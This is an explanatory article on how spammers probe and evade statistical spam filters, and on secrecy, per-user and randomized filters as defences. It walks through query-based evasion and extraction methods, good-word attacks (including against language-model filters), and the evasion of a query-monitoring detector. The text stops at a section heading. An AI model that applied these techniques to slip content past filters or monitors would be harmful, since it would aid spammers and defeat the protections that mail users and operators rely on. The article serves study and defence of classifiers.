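# Randomized, secret and per-user spam filters as defenses against spammers who test their mail

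## How a spam filter decides, and what a spammer learns by testing it

A spam filter is a program that sorts incoming email into mail the recipient probably wants and spam, the unsolicited mail that advertisers and swindlers send in bulk. Spammers can test a filter by opening an account that it protects, sending trial messages to see which ones arrive, and changing the text until a version gets through. They then send that version to millions of people. Since the early 2000s, some filter designers have proposed making such tests less useful by hiding how the filter works, giving each user a different filter, or adding randomness to its decisions. Others have argued that a filter works better when its rules are public. Comparing these positions requires knowing how an ordinary filter decides.

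### A small linear filter

Many spam filters are linear filters, which score a message by adding up the weights of its features. A feature might be a particular word, a run of exclamation marks in the subject line, or an odd hour of sending. Each has a fixed weight, positive if it suggests spam and negative if it suggests legitimate mail. If the total reaches a set threshold, the filter treats the message as spam.

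SpamAssassin, a long-running open-source filter, scores mail this way, with a default threshold of 5.0. Its rules cover much more than words, including message headers and public blocklists of senders. In SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores*, a help page for administrators, one real message matched six rules but scored only 1.3, about half of it from exclamation marks in the subject line.

Here is a smaller filter with invented weights and the same threshold of 5.0. A spammer sends it an email advertising pills without a prescription, with "!!!" in the subject and a "click here" link.

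| Feature | Weight | Original message | Two words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills" | +2.4 | +2.4 | +2.4 |
| "prescription" | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| "click here" | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| "!!!" in subject | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| "meeting" | −0.6 | | −0.6 |
| "attached" | −0.7 | | −0.7 |
| Score | | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| Verdict | | blocked | passed |

The offer is the same in both versions. The spammer has only added an unrelated line about a meeting at the bottom, and the two new words lower the score to below 5.0. Words that lower the score are called good words. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, describe spammers using this trick to fool early statistical filters. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tests the same trick on filters built from language models, by adding "magic words" to messages.

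The weights usually come from counting. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, set out the arithmetic for the naive Bayes filter, a popular design that treats each word as independent evidence. The weight of a word is the logarithm of a ratio:

weight = ln [ P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate) ]

If "pills" turns up in 11% of spam and 1% of legitimate mail, its weight is ln 11, or about 2.4. If "meeting" turns up in 5.5% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, its weight is ln 0.55, or about −0.6. The score also includes a constant for how common spam is overall.

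The decision boundary separates the messages a filter passes from those it blocks. Each message is a point x in a space with one dimension per feature, and the weights form a vector w. The boundary is where w · x equals the threshold T, which is a straight line with two features and a flat surface with more. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the distance |w · x − T| a message's gap. The pills advertisement began with a gap of 0.9 on the blocked side and ended with a gap of 0.4 on the passing side. Real filters have many more features than this example. Lowd and Meek trained theirs on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which produced almost 290,000 features.

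### False positives and false negatives

Suppose a pharmacy writes to a customer, "Your prescription pills are ready, click here to arrange delivery." The little filter scores this message 5.1 and blocks it. Blocking legitimate mail is called a false positive, and letting spam through is called a false negative.

The operator could raise the threshold to 8.0. The pharmacy's message would then arrive, but so would the original advertisement, which scored 5.9 even without good words. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, and most operators would rather let some spam through than block legitimate mail. The SpamAssassin manual calls its default of 5.0 "quite aggressive" and advises internet providers to use about 8.0 or 10.0. It recommends against deleting suspected spam automatically, because users will complain, and advises operators who insist on doing so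 to delete only messages that score 15.0 or above.

The reason is that the two errors do very different amounts of harm. A false negative costs the recipient a second or so. A false positive may be a job offer, and the recipient may never learn of it. Graham (2002), in *A Plan for Spam*, an essay that did much to popularize statistical filtering, puts missing a legitimate message at "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam for most users. Dalvi and colleagues give a general rule for turning such a judgment into a threshold. If correct verdicts count as zero, it comes down to blocking a message only when

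P(spam) / P(legitimate) > cost of a false positive / cost of a false negative.

With Graham's factor of ten, the filter should block only messages that are more than about 91% likely to be spam. Graham used a cut-off of 90%, though few of the messages scored near it.

Setting a filter to block less legitimate mail makes it easier for spammers to evade. When Lowd and Meek reduced the share of legitimate mail their filters blocked from 10% to 5%, the filters became more vulnerable to good words.

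### What one test message reveals

A query is a test message sent to a filter to see its verdict. Sending one takes no special access. Mason (2004), a SpamAssassin developer, explains in the blog post *Spam* that a spammer can open an account at AOL, Yahoo!, Hotmail, Gmail or any internet provider that uses the filter, and keep mailing it until something arrives. An account kept for this purpose is a seed mailbox. If the filter is published, the spammer can run a copy on a desktop computer and doesn't need the account. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) mentions a company that already offered to run customers' mail through SpamAssassin and report whether it would pass.

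The two kinds of testing give a spammer different amounts of information. A spammer running SpamAssassin at home can see a message's score and which rules produced it, while one watching a seed mailbox usually sees only whether the message went to the inbox or the spam folder. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes attackers who can see a model's numerical scores from attackers who see only its final decision.

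In the example, "meeting" alone lowers the advertisement's score to 5.3, and "attached" alone lowers it to 5.2. Both versions still go to the spam folder, so a spammer who tried the words one at a time would conclude that neither helps. The spammer can learn about a word from the verdict only when the message is already close enough to the boundary for that word to change the verdict.

### One passing message, or the whole boundary

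A spammer who sends queries may be trying to evade the filter or to reverse engineer it. Evasion means changing a spam message so that the filter passes it. Reverse engineering means working out the filter's weights or boundary to predict how it will classify new messages.

A spammer needs to know far less to evade a filter than to identify it. Once the version with "meeting" and "attached" arrives, the spammer has a message to send but still knows almost nothing about the filter. A filter in which "attached" weighs −3 and "meeting" weighs nothing would have given the same two verdicts. Finding out which filter is the real one would take more queries and would not increase the spammer's sales.

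What the spammer does care about is how much of the sales pitch survives. Lowd and Meek make this precise. They start from the message the spammer would most like to send, xᵃ, and charge a price aᵢ for changing each feature i:

cost(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

A filter's minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost at which any message passes. Deleting "pills" would lower the advertisement's score to 3.5 and get it through, but the advertisement would no longer name its product. Deleting the link would also work, but the reader would have nothing to click. Deleting the exclamation marks would lose little, but the score would still be 5.1, which is too high to pass. If removing any part of the pitch costs 10 and every other change costs 1, the minimal adversarial cost is 2, because no single change costing 1 is enough but two are. The spammer in the example has already found a message with that minimum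 cost without learning any of the filter's weights.

Theory supports this for filters of realistic size. Lowd and Meek proved that when features are words that are either present or absent, deciding whether a given word can ever change a linear filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast as the vocabulary grows. Yet for these filters, if every change counts equally, a spammer can always find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the number of features. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, found a similar contrast for a wider family of filters, including some with curved boundaries. Learning the whole boundary can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features. Finding a passing message with close to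 the minimum change often does not, because the spammer needs only one message that would pass under every filter still consistent with the answers so far.

For a single large mailing, a spammer usually needs only one message that passes the filter. Learning more about the filter is useful because that message stops working once recipients report it and the operator retrains the filter, and a spammer with twenty products would rather not start again for each. A list of words that reliably make mail look legitimate is a sensible compromise, since it can be used in many messages and takes much less learning than the filter's whole boundary between spam and legitimate mail.

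A message that passes the filter is worth more to a spammer when more mailboxes use the same filter. *Obfuscation of spam filter*, a Microsoft patent on randomizing filters, describes the problem: if a filter gives the same verdict for every user, a spammer can find a passing message by trial and error and then send it to "potentially millions of people". Lowd and Meek think roughly 100,000 queries would be reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Graham put the response rate to spam at 15 per million at best. At that rate, 10 million emails bring in at most 150 replies, and one message to each of 1,000 accounts most likely brings in none.

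### Three defenses and their opposite

The results on queries assume that the filter does not change and always gives the same answer for the same message. Each defense undermines part of this assumption.

An operator can keep the filter's features, weights and threshold secret. Spammers then have no copy to test on their own machines, so they have to guess which features matter and send a real message for each test.

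An operator can also give each user a different filter. Graham proposed training each filter on its user's own mail. In his mail, the word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, was strong evidence that a message was legitimate, but it would not help a spammer get past most other people's filters. A message that passes in a seed mailbox may therefore fail nearly everywhere else.

Or the operator can randomize the verdict, as Microsoft proposes, by adding a small number to each score. The number is either random or calculated by a hidden method from the time, the recipient or the message. The edited advertisement at 4.6 would pass with 0.1 added and fail with 0.7 added, and the spammer could not tell whether the last edit or the hidden number had changed the outcome.

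SpamAssassin's developers publish their rules and weights. In *Wouldn't a secret ruleset work better?*, they acknowledge that publication alerts some spammers, but they regard secrecy as "security through obscurity", the mistake of relying on an attacker's ignorance.

The disagreement comes down to four questions.

1. Does randomness pay against mass mailing? A filter that passes a borderline message half the time still delivers five million copies of a ten-million-copy mailing, so the answer depends on what the spammer could have achieved against a fixed filter.
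2. How well can spammers see the filter's verdicts? All the arithmetic of queries assumes that a seed mailbox gives a true picture of what happens to everyone else's mail.
3. Do repeated tests cancel the randomness? A spammer who sends the same message a hundred times can count how often it arrives, unless the hidden number stays the same each time.
4. What do the defenses cost legitimate mail? The pharmacy's message sits near the threshold too, and whatever makes the verdict uncertain for the spammer can make it uncertain for the pharmacy.

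## The view that any fixed filter can be worked out by testing it

Hiding, varying or randomizing a filter is worth the trouble only if spammers can defeat a filter that stays the same. In 2005 Lowd and Meek studied mathematically how many test messages a spammer needs to find a version of the spam that passes the filter and is nearly as good as the best one possible. They found the number manageable for linear filters, and later researchers reached similar results for many other filters. But the proofs assume a spammer with unusual advantages, and some of their assumptions fit email badly.

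### What the spammer starts with

In Lowd and Meek's model, the spammer starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it passes. The spammer can then test any other message, but sees only whether the filter blocks it, not its score. Learning theorists call such a test a membership query.

The spammer tries to get close to the filter's minimal adversarial cost, the lowest cost of any changes that get the advertisement through. Lowd and Meek call a family of filters ACRE learnable (for "adversarial classifier reverse engineering") if one procedure always finds a message of exactly that cost, whichever filter in the family the spammer faces. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and the space needed to write down the filter and the two starting messages. If the procedure guarantees only a message costing at most k times the minimum, the family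 is ACRE k-learnable. Nelson and colleagues later renamed the problem "near-optimal evasion" because evasion doesn't require reverse engineering.

Some fixed filters do not meet this definition. One example is a filter that passes exactly two messages and blocks everything else. A spammer who knows the worse of the two can find the better one only by luck or by searching through exponentially many messages. So testing does not defeat every fixed filter. No mail service could run on that filter, though, and Lowd and Meek's positive results concern a type of filter that is in use.

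### Features that vary by degree

The easier case is a linear filter whose features can take any value, which is roughly true of counts and measurements. The spammer proceeds in four steps.

1. Find two messages that differ in one feature and get different verdicts. The spammer takes the blocked message and changes its features one at a time to match the passing message. At some point the verdict must flip, and the feature changed last is responsible. Lowd and Meek call the resulting pair a sign witness, because it proves whether that feature's weight is positive or negative. This step takes at most one query per feature.
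2. Move to the boundary. The spammer adjusts that one feature by binary search, halving the remaining distance with each query, until a passing message lies almost exactly on the boundary. Only the ratios between weights matter, so the spammer can call this feature's weight 1. Moving the feature one unit back into the passing side then gives a message with a known gap of about 1.
3. Measure every other feature. Starting from that message, the spammer changes one feature by larger and larger amounts until the filter blocks the message, then narrows down the exact point by binary search. If it takes four units of a feature to use up the gap of 1, its weight is about a quarter.
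4. Pick the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, and change only that feature in the original advertisement until it passes.

Changing a single feature is enough because the score and the cost are both sums. The pills advertisement's score had to fall by 0.9. Suppose the spammer could add fractions of a word, at a cost of 1 per unit. Adding only "attached", with its weight of −0.7, would cost about 1.29. Adding only "meeting", with its weight of −0.6, would cost 1.5, and any mixture of the two would fall in between.

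Lowd and Meek proved that, for any positive ε the spammer chooses, this procedure finds a passing message whose cost is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. The number of queries grows only logarithmically in 1/ε. In this case the spammer does reverse engineer the filter, because step 3 recovers the weights that matter to within a factor of 1 + ε.

### Words that are present or absent

Most of the features in Lowd and Meek's own filters were words, which a message either contains or doesn't. A spammer can't change such a feature by a fractional amount, so binary search no longer works and the spammer can't build a message with a known gap between its score and the filter's threshold.

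Lowd and Meek proved that, in this setting, deciding whether a word can ever change the verdict is NP-complete. Suppose four words have weights of 4, 6, 9 and 14, a fifth has a weight of 0.5, and the filter blocks anything that scores above 20. The fifth word can change the verdict only on a message that scores exactly 20 without it, such as one containing the words that weigh 6 and 14. With thousands of words, deciding whether any combination adds up to exactly the threshold is the subset sum problem, a standard NP-complete problem. Lowd and Meek's proof turns any subset sum problem into a filter of this kind.

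A word that can change the verdict on only one message in a vast number is almost never useful for evasion, and a word with no sign witness never changes any verdict. The spammer therefore has little reason to resolve such words and can work on the message directly.

Lowd and Meek's procedure for this case starts from a message that passes the filter and counts how many changes separate it from the advertisement the spammer wants to send. It tries undoing each change, and leaves it undone if the message still passes. Then it tries replacing any two changes with one new change. It stops when neither step works.

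For example, suppose the pills advertisement passes with the extra words "meeting" (−0.6), "Tuesday" (−0.2), "regards" (−0.3) and "minutes" (−0.2). The spammer can't see these numbers. Removing "meeting" gets the message blocked, so the spammer puts it back. Without "Tuesday" the message still passes, with a score of 4.8, so the spammer leaves that word out. Removing either "regards" or "minutes" gets the message blocked again. The spammer then tries swapping words and finds that "attached" can replace both "regards" and "minutes". That leaves "meeting" and "attached", the same pair as before, and no single good word in the example can replace both.

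The swaps keep the result within twice the minimum number of changes. Suppose a passing message existed with fewer than half as many changes as the spammer's current message. Its changes together would have to lower the score enough to pass, so the best of them would have to lower it by more than the two weakest changes in the current message combined. But then the procedure would have replaced those two changes with that one and carried on.

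Since the guarantee treats every change as equally bad for the spammer, the spammer could end up with a message that no longer contains the word "pills". The spammer can avoid this by ruling out changes to the sales pitch, provided they can find a message that gets past the filter and already contains the pitch.

### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tried the procedure for words on a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, both of which they had trained on the 500,000 Hotmail messages. The maximum entropy filter also adds up weights, but it sets them jointly to best predict which messages users had labeled as spam.

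The simulated spammer did not know the filters' 290,000 or so features and could add or remove only words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 English words chosen at random. Every change counted as 1. Lowd and Meek also sped up the procedure by remembering changes that had already failed and testing far fewer pairs. They ran it 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

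| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost compared with minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
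| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

In every row, the median result was within 17% of the minimum cost. The worst result was 50% above the minimum, while the guarantee allowed up to 100%. The short lists did almost as well as the dictionary while using about a tenth as many queries, so a spammer doesn't need to know most of what the filter looks at.

The query counts are less impressive. Both dictionary medians exceed the 100,000 queries that Lowd and Meek thought reasonable for a mailing of ten million, and they cover getting only a single message through. Much of the effort goes into trimming the last few unnecessary words, which few spammers would bother to do.

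The table also leaves out the runs that failed. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the simulated spammer couldn't begin its attack because it never found a sign witness. It could change words only in the body of the message, and sometimes other features, such as those in the headers, determined the classification regardless of the body. Lowd and Meek expected a real spammer to get around this by editing the subject line or starting from another pair of messages, which seems plausible, though they didn't test it.

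However, Lowd and Meek set the thresholds so that each filter blocked 10% of legitimate mail, which is more than most users would tolerate. They attributed part of that figure to volunteers mislabeling their own mail. Most operators prefer more lenient settings, which would have made evasion easier.

### A list of good words takes fewer queries

Lowd and Meek's other 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, describes an attack closer to what a working spammer would want. The spammer looks for a list of good words to paste into many messages, instead of perfecting one.

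A single word can change the filter's decision only on a message near the boundary, so Lowd and Meek first construct a message that the filter barely blocks. They turn a legitimate message into spam one word at a time, until the filter classifies it as spam. Then they add each dictionary word in turn to this message. Any word that makes it pass is a good word. They call this the First-N attack because it stops after finding a set number of good words. A slower attack, Best-N, also compares good words with spammy ones to find the strongest good words.

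They measured each attack by how many words it takes to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Only First-N needs few queries. It averaged under 5,000, and in more than 60% of runs it found 100 good words in fewer than 1,000 queries. Best-N roughly halves the number of words again but takes sixteen to twenty times as many queries, and a spammer willing to add 59 words doesn't need it.

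The row without testing is a problem for any defense that works by making tests less informative. For that attack, Lowd and Meek chose words that are common in public collections of English, such as news articles, but rare in a public archive of spam. The collection that worked best against naive Bayes worked worst against maximum entropy, and a spammer who can't test wouldn't know which to use. Random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers were already padding their mail with them that a random word was more likely to raise the spam score than lower it.

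### Filters with curved boundaries

Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to what they call convex-inducing classifiers, which are filters where either the blocked messages or the passing messages form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two points in it stays inside it. Both regions are convex for a linear filter. If a filter passes everything inside a sphere around typical mail and blocks the rest, the passing region is convex, so the results cover that filter too.

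Suppose the blocked region is the convex one, and the spammer wants to know whether any message with cost at most C will pass. With D features, 2D queries are enough. For each feature, the spammer tests one message that raises it as far as C allows and one that lowers it as far as C allows. Every message within the limit is a weighted average of these extreme ones, so if the filter blocks them all, convexity means that it blocks every message within the limit, and the spammer must raise C. If one passes, the spammer has an evasion and can try a smaller C.

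The number of rounds, L, is small. It is 7, for example, if the spammer initially knows the minimum cost only to within a factor of 1,024 and wants to come within 10% of it. Nelson and colleagues order the queries so that the total number grows in proportion to L + √L·D, and they prove that any method guaranteed to succeed needs at least D or L queries, whichever is larger. In the worst case, a spammer facing 23,000 features of this kind has to send at least 23,000 tests.

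When the passing region is the convex one, the number of queries their method needs grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. Because that is polynomial, the filter counts as efficiently evadable. But with 1,000 features, D⁵ is 10¹⁵, which is more tests than any spammer will send. "Polynomial" here means that the filter lacks a certain kind of mathematical protection, not that anyone can beat it.

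The results also depend on how the spammer measures the changes to a message. Those above assume a weighted sum of the individual changes, which Nelson and colleagues consider natural for edits to email. If the spammer instead measures the straight-line distance from the original message, and the blocked region is convex, every method needs exponentially many queries in the worst case. By their formula, getting within a factor of two of the minimum distance with 1,000 features could take more than 10⁶² queries.

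### Whatever the defender can learn

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, reached a broader conclusion with a much shorter proof. In their Theorem 2.1, the defender needs a family of candidate filters and a learning algorithm that can pick a nearly optimal one from a reasonable number of labeled messages. An attacker can collect messages and label each one with the filter's verdict. The defender's filter belongs to the family and fits those labels perfectly, so the attacker can run the same kind of algorithm on this data and, with high probability, get a copy that disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of messages. The amount of data required grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

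Vorobeychik and Li argue that the shape of a filter's boundary doesn't matter, because no defender could efficiently train the convex-inducing filters that take exponentially many queries to reverse engineer. They tested the idea on Enron email with naive Bayes and with support vector machines, which look for the boundary that best separates two classes. The reverse-engineered copies were much closer to the original filter for support vector machines, the more effective learner of the two, so a better learning algorithm helps the attacker as well as the defender.

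This is the strongest general argument that a fixed filter can be worked out from its verdicts, but the error ε is only an average over mail of the kind the attacker sampled. A copy that agrees with the filter on 99% of that mail could still be wrong about a heavily edited pills advertisement, which resembles very little of the sample. The theorem is also compatible with Lowd and Meek's hardness result, because a copy can have the wrong sign for a word that rarely matters and still be accurate on average. The attacker also needs a realistic sample of mail, including legitimate mail, which Lowd and Meek assumed the average spammer would have trouble getting.

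### Where the assumptions fit email badly

All of the query algorithms assume that the spammer knows the filter's features and can produce a message with any combination of them. This is nearly true for words, since anyone can guess that a filter looks at words and can type "meeting" into a message. It is less true of features computed from headers or from the text as a whole. In *Classifier Evasion*, a paper on open problems, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues point out that several emails may have identical features and that some combinations of features match no possible email.

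Language models have probably made this obstacle smaller. *Label Forensics* (2025) describes a way to probe a text classifier that returns only labels and accepts only natural sentences. An open-source language model generates varied test sentences, and another component converts sentences into points in a continuous space and back. The method is intended for investigating classifiers rather than evading them, but a spammer also needs plausible text that maps close to a chosen point.

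The theory also accounts only for the number of queries, but in practice a long run of tests can expose the spammer. Nelson and colleagues admit that their algorithms make the spammer's intentions easier to infer by searching outward from the advertisement itself, and First-N sends thousands of messages that differ by a single word. Spammers can respond by opening more accounts or sending more slowly. Lowd and Meek note that much of the testing can run in parallel, so a limit on each account would slow it down without stopping it.

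The guarantees also assume that the spammer sees every verdict correctly. They no longer apply as stated if a seed mailbox doesn't accurately show what happens to other people's mail, or if the filter adds noise to its answers. Lowd and Meek doubted that noise would help much, since a spammer can repeat a test. A filter that reveals more than its verdicts is far easier to work out. *Classifier Evasion* notes that when a linear filter reveals its scores, D + 1 queries are enough to solve for all its weights exactly.

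Finally, the filter has to stay the same while the spammer works and for long enough afterward to make the work worthwhile. On this point, Lowd and Meek produced evidence against their own attack. They gave the spammer a list of 1,000 good words and allowed up to 100 of them to be added to each spam message. With First-N, the original naive Bayes filter let through 63% of the spam it had previously blocked, and with Best-N it let through 87%. The original maximum entropy filter let through more than 99% with either method.

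They then retrained the filters on 5,000 more messages, with the spam doctored in the same way, and gave these messages extra weight. The same attacks now reduced the amount of blocked spam by at most 0.15%, because good words stop indicating legitimate mail once enough spam contains them.

The test was preliminary, and the simulated spammer did not look for new words after the retraining. Lowd and Meek say they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists. It isn't obvious that they can, since First-N needs only 3,000 to 4,000 queries. The experiment does show that even an ordinary filter, with no secrecy or randomness, stays fixed only until it is next retrained. Retraining is also risky, because spammers who know that a filter learns from their tests may be able to teach it mistakes. *Classifier Evasion* leaves open whether they could do that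 and evade the filter at the same time.

### Query attacks in 2025 and 2026

Later research on neural networks has kept the distinction between copying a classifier and evading it, and copying remains hard. Carlini and colleagues, in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), gave a method for recovering a network's internal weights from its labels alone in polynomial time. Ito, Miura and Todo, in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), argued that the method does not always run in polynomial time. It relies on catching each artificial neuron as it switches on or off, but some neurons are almost always on, and catching them switching becomes exponentially harder in deeper networks. Ito and colleagues proposed recovering the missing weights from the next layer instead.

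The following year, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026), in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, carried out the whole attack on trained networks without looking inside them. Their copies gave the same labels as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 random inputs. The networks were tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, and were trained to recognize small pictures of digits or clothing. For each six-layer network, the attack collected 400,000 points where the boundary between two labels bends because a neuron switches on or off. The attackers also knew the network's layout and could submit any input they liked, including ones that look like nothing recognizable, whereas a spammer can only submit emails.

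Evasion now takes far fewer queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial image-labeling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, using only the top label each returned. They counted an attack as successful if it made the label wrong without changing any pixel by more than 5% of its range. One version of their method succeeded on 75% of images at Tencent, 90% at Baidu and all of them at the other two, with about 20 queries per successful attack. When they allowed changes of up to 10%, it succeeded on at least 97% of images at every service, with about 16 queries.

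These figures don't contradict the proof by Nelson and colleagues that finding a near-minimal evasion can take exponentially many queries when the cost is the largest change to any one feature, which is also how Liu and colleagues limit changes to pixels. The proof covers the worst case over all filters with a convex blocked region, and it concerns getting close to the minimum. Liu and colleagues needed only some change within a fixed limit, and they started from a good guess about which patterns tend to confuse image classifiers. The lists of good words that Lowd and Meek compiled without testing are a cruder guess of the same sort.

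Some defenders now try to detect the testing itself. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) explains that attacks using only labels often need up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, a weakness these defenders hope to exploit. Liu and colleagues tried their attack against Blacklight, a detector that raises an alarm when too many recent queries resemble one another. Blacklight caught almost every run of the competing attacks, but no runs of theirs once they had added a little random noise to each query.

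It is unclear how far this applies to spam. An attacker can slightly change tens of thousands of pixels in an image without anyone noticing, whereas readers can see every word added to an advertisement. A spammer also has to infer the filter's verdict from what arrives in a mailbox, while a labeling service answers each query directly. But a spammer can tolerate a paragraph of irrelevant text far more easily than an image attacker can tolerate visible damage to the picture.

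## The case for keeping the filter secret

Lowd and Meek's quicker method for finding good words, First-N, took about 3,000 queries against naive Bayes. A spammer with a copy of the filter can run those queries on a laptop in a few seconds, without the operator seeing any of them. If the filter is linear and its weights are public, the spammer can skip the attack, because the good words are the ones with negative weights. Without a copy, the spammer has to send about 3,000 messages through a real mail service, check where each one lands, and replace any accounts that the operator shuts down.

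Secrecy can also hide which features the spammer should vary. Suppose the small filter from the pills example also adds 0.7 to anything sent between midnight and 5 a.m. The version with "meeting" and "attached" scores 4.6 at noon and passes, but at 2 a.m. it scores 5.3 and goes to the spam folder. A spammer who doesn't know that the time of day affects the score could test two sets of words at different hours and attribute a difference caused by the time to the words. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer had a related problem in some of its failed runs, where features it couldn't change had determined the result.

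Keeping the filter secret makes a spammer's work harder, although SpamAssassin's developers dismiss it as security through obscurity. How much harder depends on what the operator hides and how long it stays hidden.

### What an operator can hide

| Secret | What the spammer loses | How it leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | Knowing what kind of boundary to look for | Company publications; guessing among a few common designs |
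| Features | The ability to vary them on purpose | Guessing; software on users' computers; test messages |
| Weights | A copy to test at home | Publication; query attacks |
| Training mail | The means to rebuild the filter closely | Similar mail from elsewhere; retraining on the spammer's own messages |
| Score | Seeing how far each edit moved the message | Headers that the filter adds to messages |
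| Verdict | Any feedback from the filter | Seed mailboxes |

The algorithm is hard to keep secret because companies like to talk about it. Proofpoint, which sells email filtering to businesses, explains on its website that it classifies job titles with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The company also recommends transformers for analyzing email.

Features can leak when part of the system runs on other people's machines. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, describes a 2021 exercise in which researchers at the antivirus company Kaspersky attacked one of the company's own malware detection models. In this type of detector, software on the user's computer works out the features and sends them to the company's servers. Knowing the features was enough for the researchers to get most of their altered malware past the model without looking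 inside it.

Hiding the filter's verdict on each message would help most, since every query attack depends on learning it. But a mail service has to put each message somewhere, such as the inbox or the spam folder, and a spammer with an account can see where a test message went. Spammers also beat AOL's filter, even though it was unpublished.

### Which secrets are likely to last

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues considered which of these secrets a defender can count on. Their main example was a program that detects network break-ins, but they meant the reasoning to cover spam filters too.

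A secret algorithm would be a strong defense if it stayed secret. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of boundary the filter uses might need a number of tests proportional to the number of possible messages. If messages differ only in which of 20 words they contain, there are more than a million possibilities. An attacker who knows the algorithm may need only "a few well-chosen probes". Barreno and colleagues still assume that the attacker knows it, as is standard practice in computer security. This is a sensible precaution because an operator can't quickly replace a whole design after it leaks.

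They are more hopeful about features, and think that keeping them secret may be realistic for systems with few deployments. Each copy of a filter installed at a customer's site is another that someone could take apart, so a webmail provider that runs its filter only on its own servers should find secrecy easier than a company that ships its filter to thousands of customers. Hidden features can also protect a filter after its boundary has leaked. Many filters convert a message into a list of numbers before judging it, and an attacker who knows which numbers would pass may still be unable to write a message that produces them.

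Barreno and colleagues doubt that keeping the training mail secret helps the defender much, because attackers already know a lot about the problem the filter is meant to solve. A spammer has plenty of spam and can get legitimate mail from a personal inbox or public collections such as the Enron emails. But a personal inbox is a poor sample of what millions of other people receive, so Lowd and Meek had some reason to doubt that spammers could get the legitimate mail they would need.

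In a later paper, *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) assume that the attacker knows the training algorithm and, in many cases, has partial or complete information about the training data. They consider this accurate in most cases, but if they are wrong, they would rather overestimate attackers than underestimate them. They did not measure what spammers actually know.

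Secrecy also limits how much mail a filter can learn from. A filter trained on one person's mail is hard for outsiders to copy, but it has little mail to learn from and may have no examples of a new kind of spam when that person first receives it. A filter trained on everyone's mail adapts sooner, but a spam message that gets past it works against every user. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues observed that many systems already combined the two kinds of training, and that nobody yet understood well how this affected secrecy.

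### Why a score gives away more than a verdict

Nelson and colleagues' point that D + 1 queries reveal a linear filter with D features is easy to check on the pills example. The filter's score for a message is

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_D x_D

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it isn't, and b is a constant. The spammer doesn't know the D weights or the constant, which makes D + 1 unknowns. Each message with a visible score supplies one equation. The example has six features, so seven messages are enough, as long as none of the equations follows from the others.

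| Test message | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Original advertisement | 5.9 | blocked |
| Without "pills" | 3.5 | passed |
| Without "prescription" | 4.4 | passed |
| Without "click here" | 4.7 | passed |
| Without "!!!" | 5.1 | blocked |
| With "meeting" added | 5.3 | blocked |
| With "attached" added | 5.2 | blocked |

Comparing each score with the first gives the weight of one word. Removing "pills" lowers the score by 2.4, so "pills" weighs +2.4. Adding "meeting" lowers it by 0.6, so "meeting" weighs −0.6. The four weights in the original advertisement add up to 5.9, which equals the first score, so the constant is zero.

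A spammer who sees only the last column still has no sign that either good word helps, but one who also sees the scores can work out that adding both would lower the advertisement's score to 4.6. The advertisement would then pass, because a message scoring 4.7 already has. The spammer can work this out without sending it or knowing that the threshold is 5.0.

The advantage of seeing scores grows with the vocabulary. A spammer who wants to rank 1,000 common words needs 1,001 scored messages. Best-N, which looks for the strongest good words using only verdicts, took about 62,000 queries against naive Bayes. Rounding the scores helps the defender very little. If the filter rounds to one decimal place, the spammer's estimates of the weights in this example could be off by up to 0.1, which is still accurate enough to pick out the best words.

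The spammer can get the equations from any sufficiently varied collection of scored messages, not only from careful edits of one advertisement. If the filter isn't linear, the spammer can't solve for its weights this way but can still train a copy on the scored messages.

### How outsiders copied Proofpoint's scores

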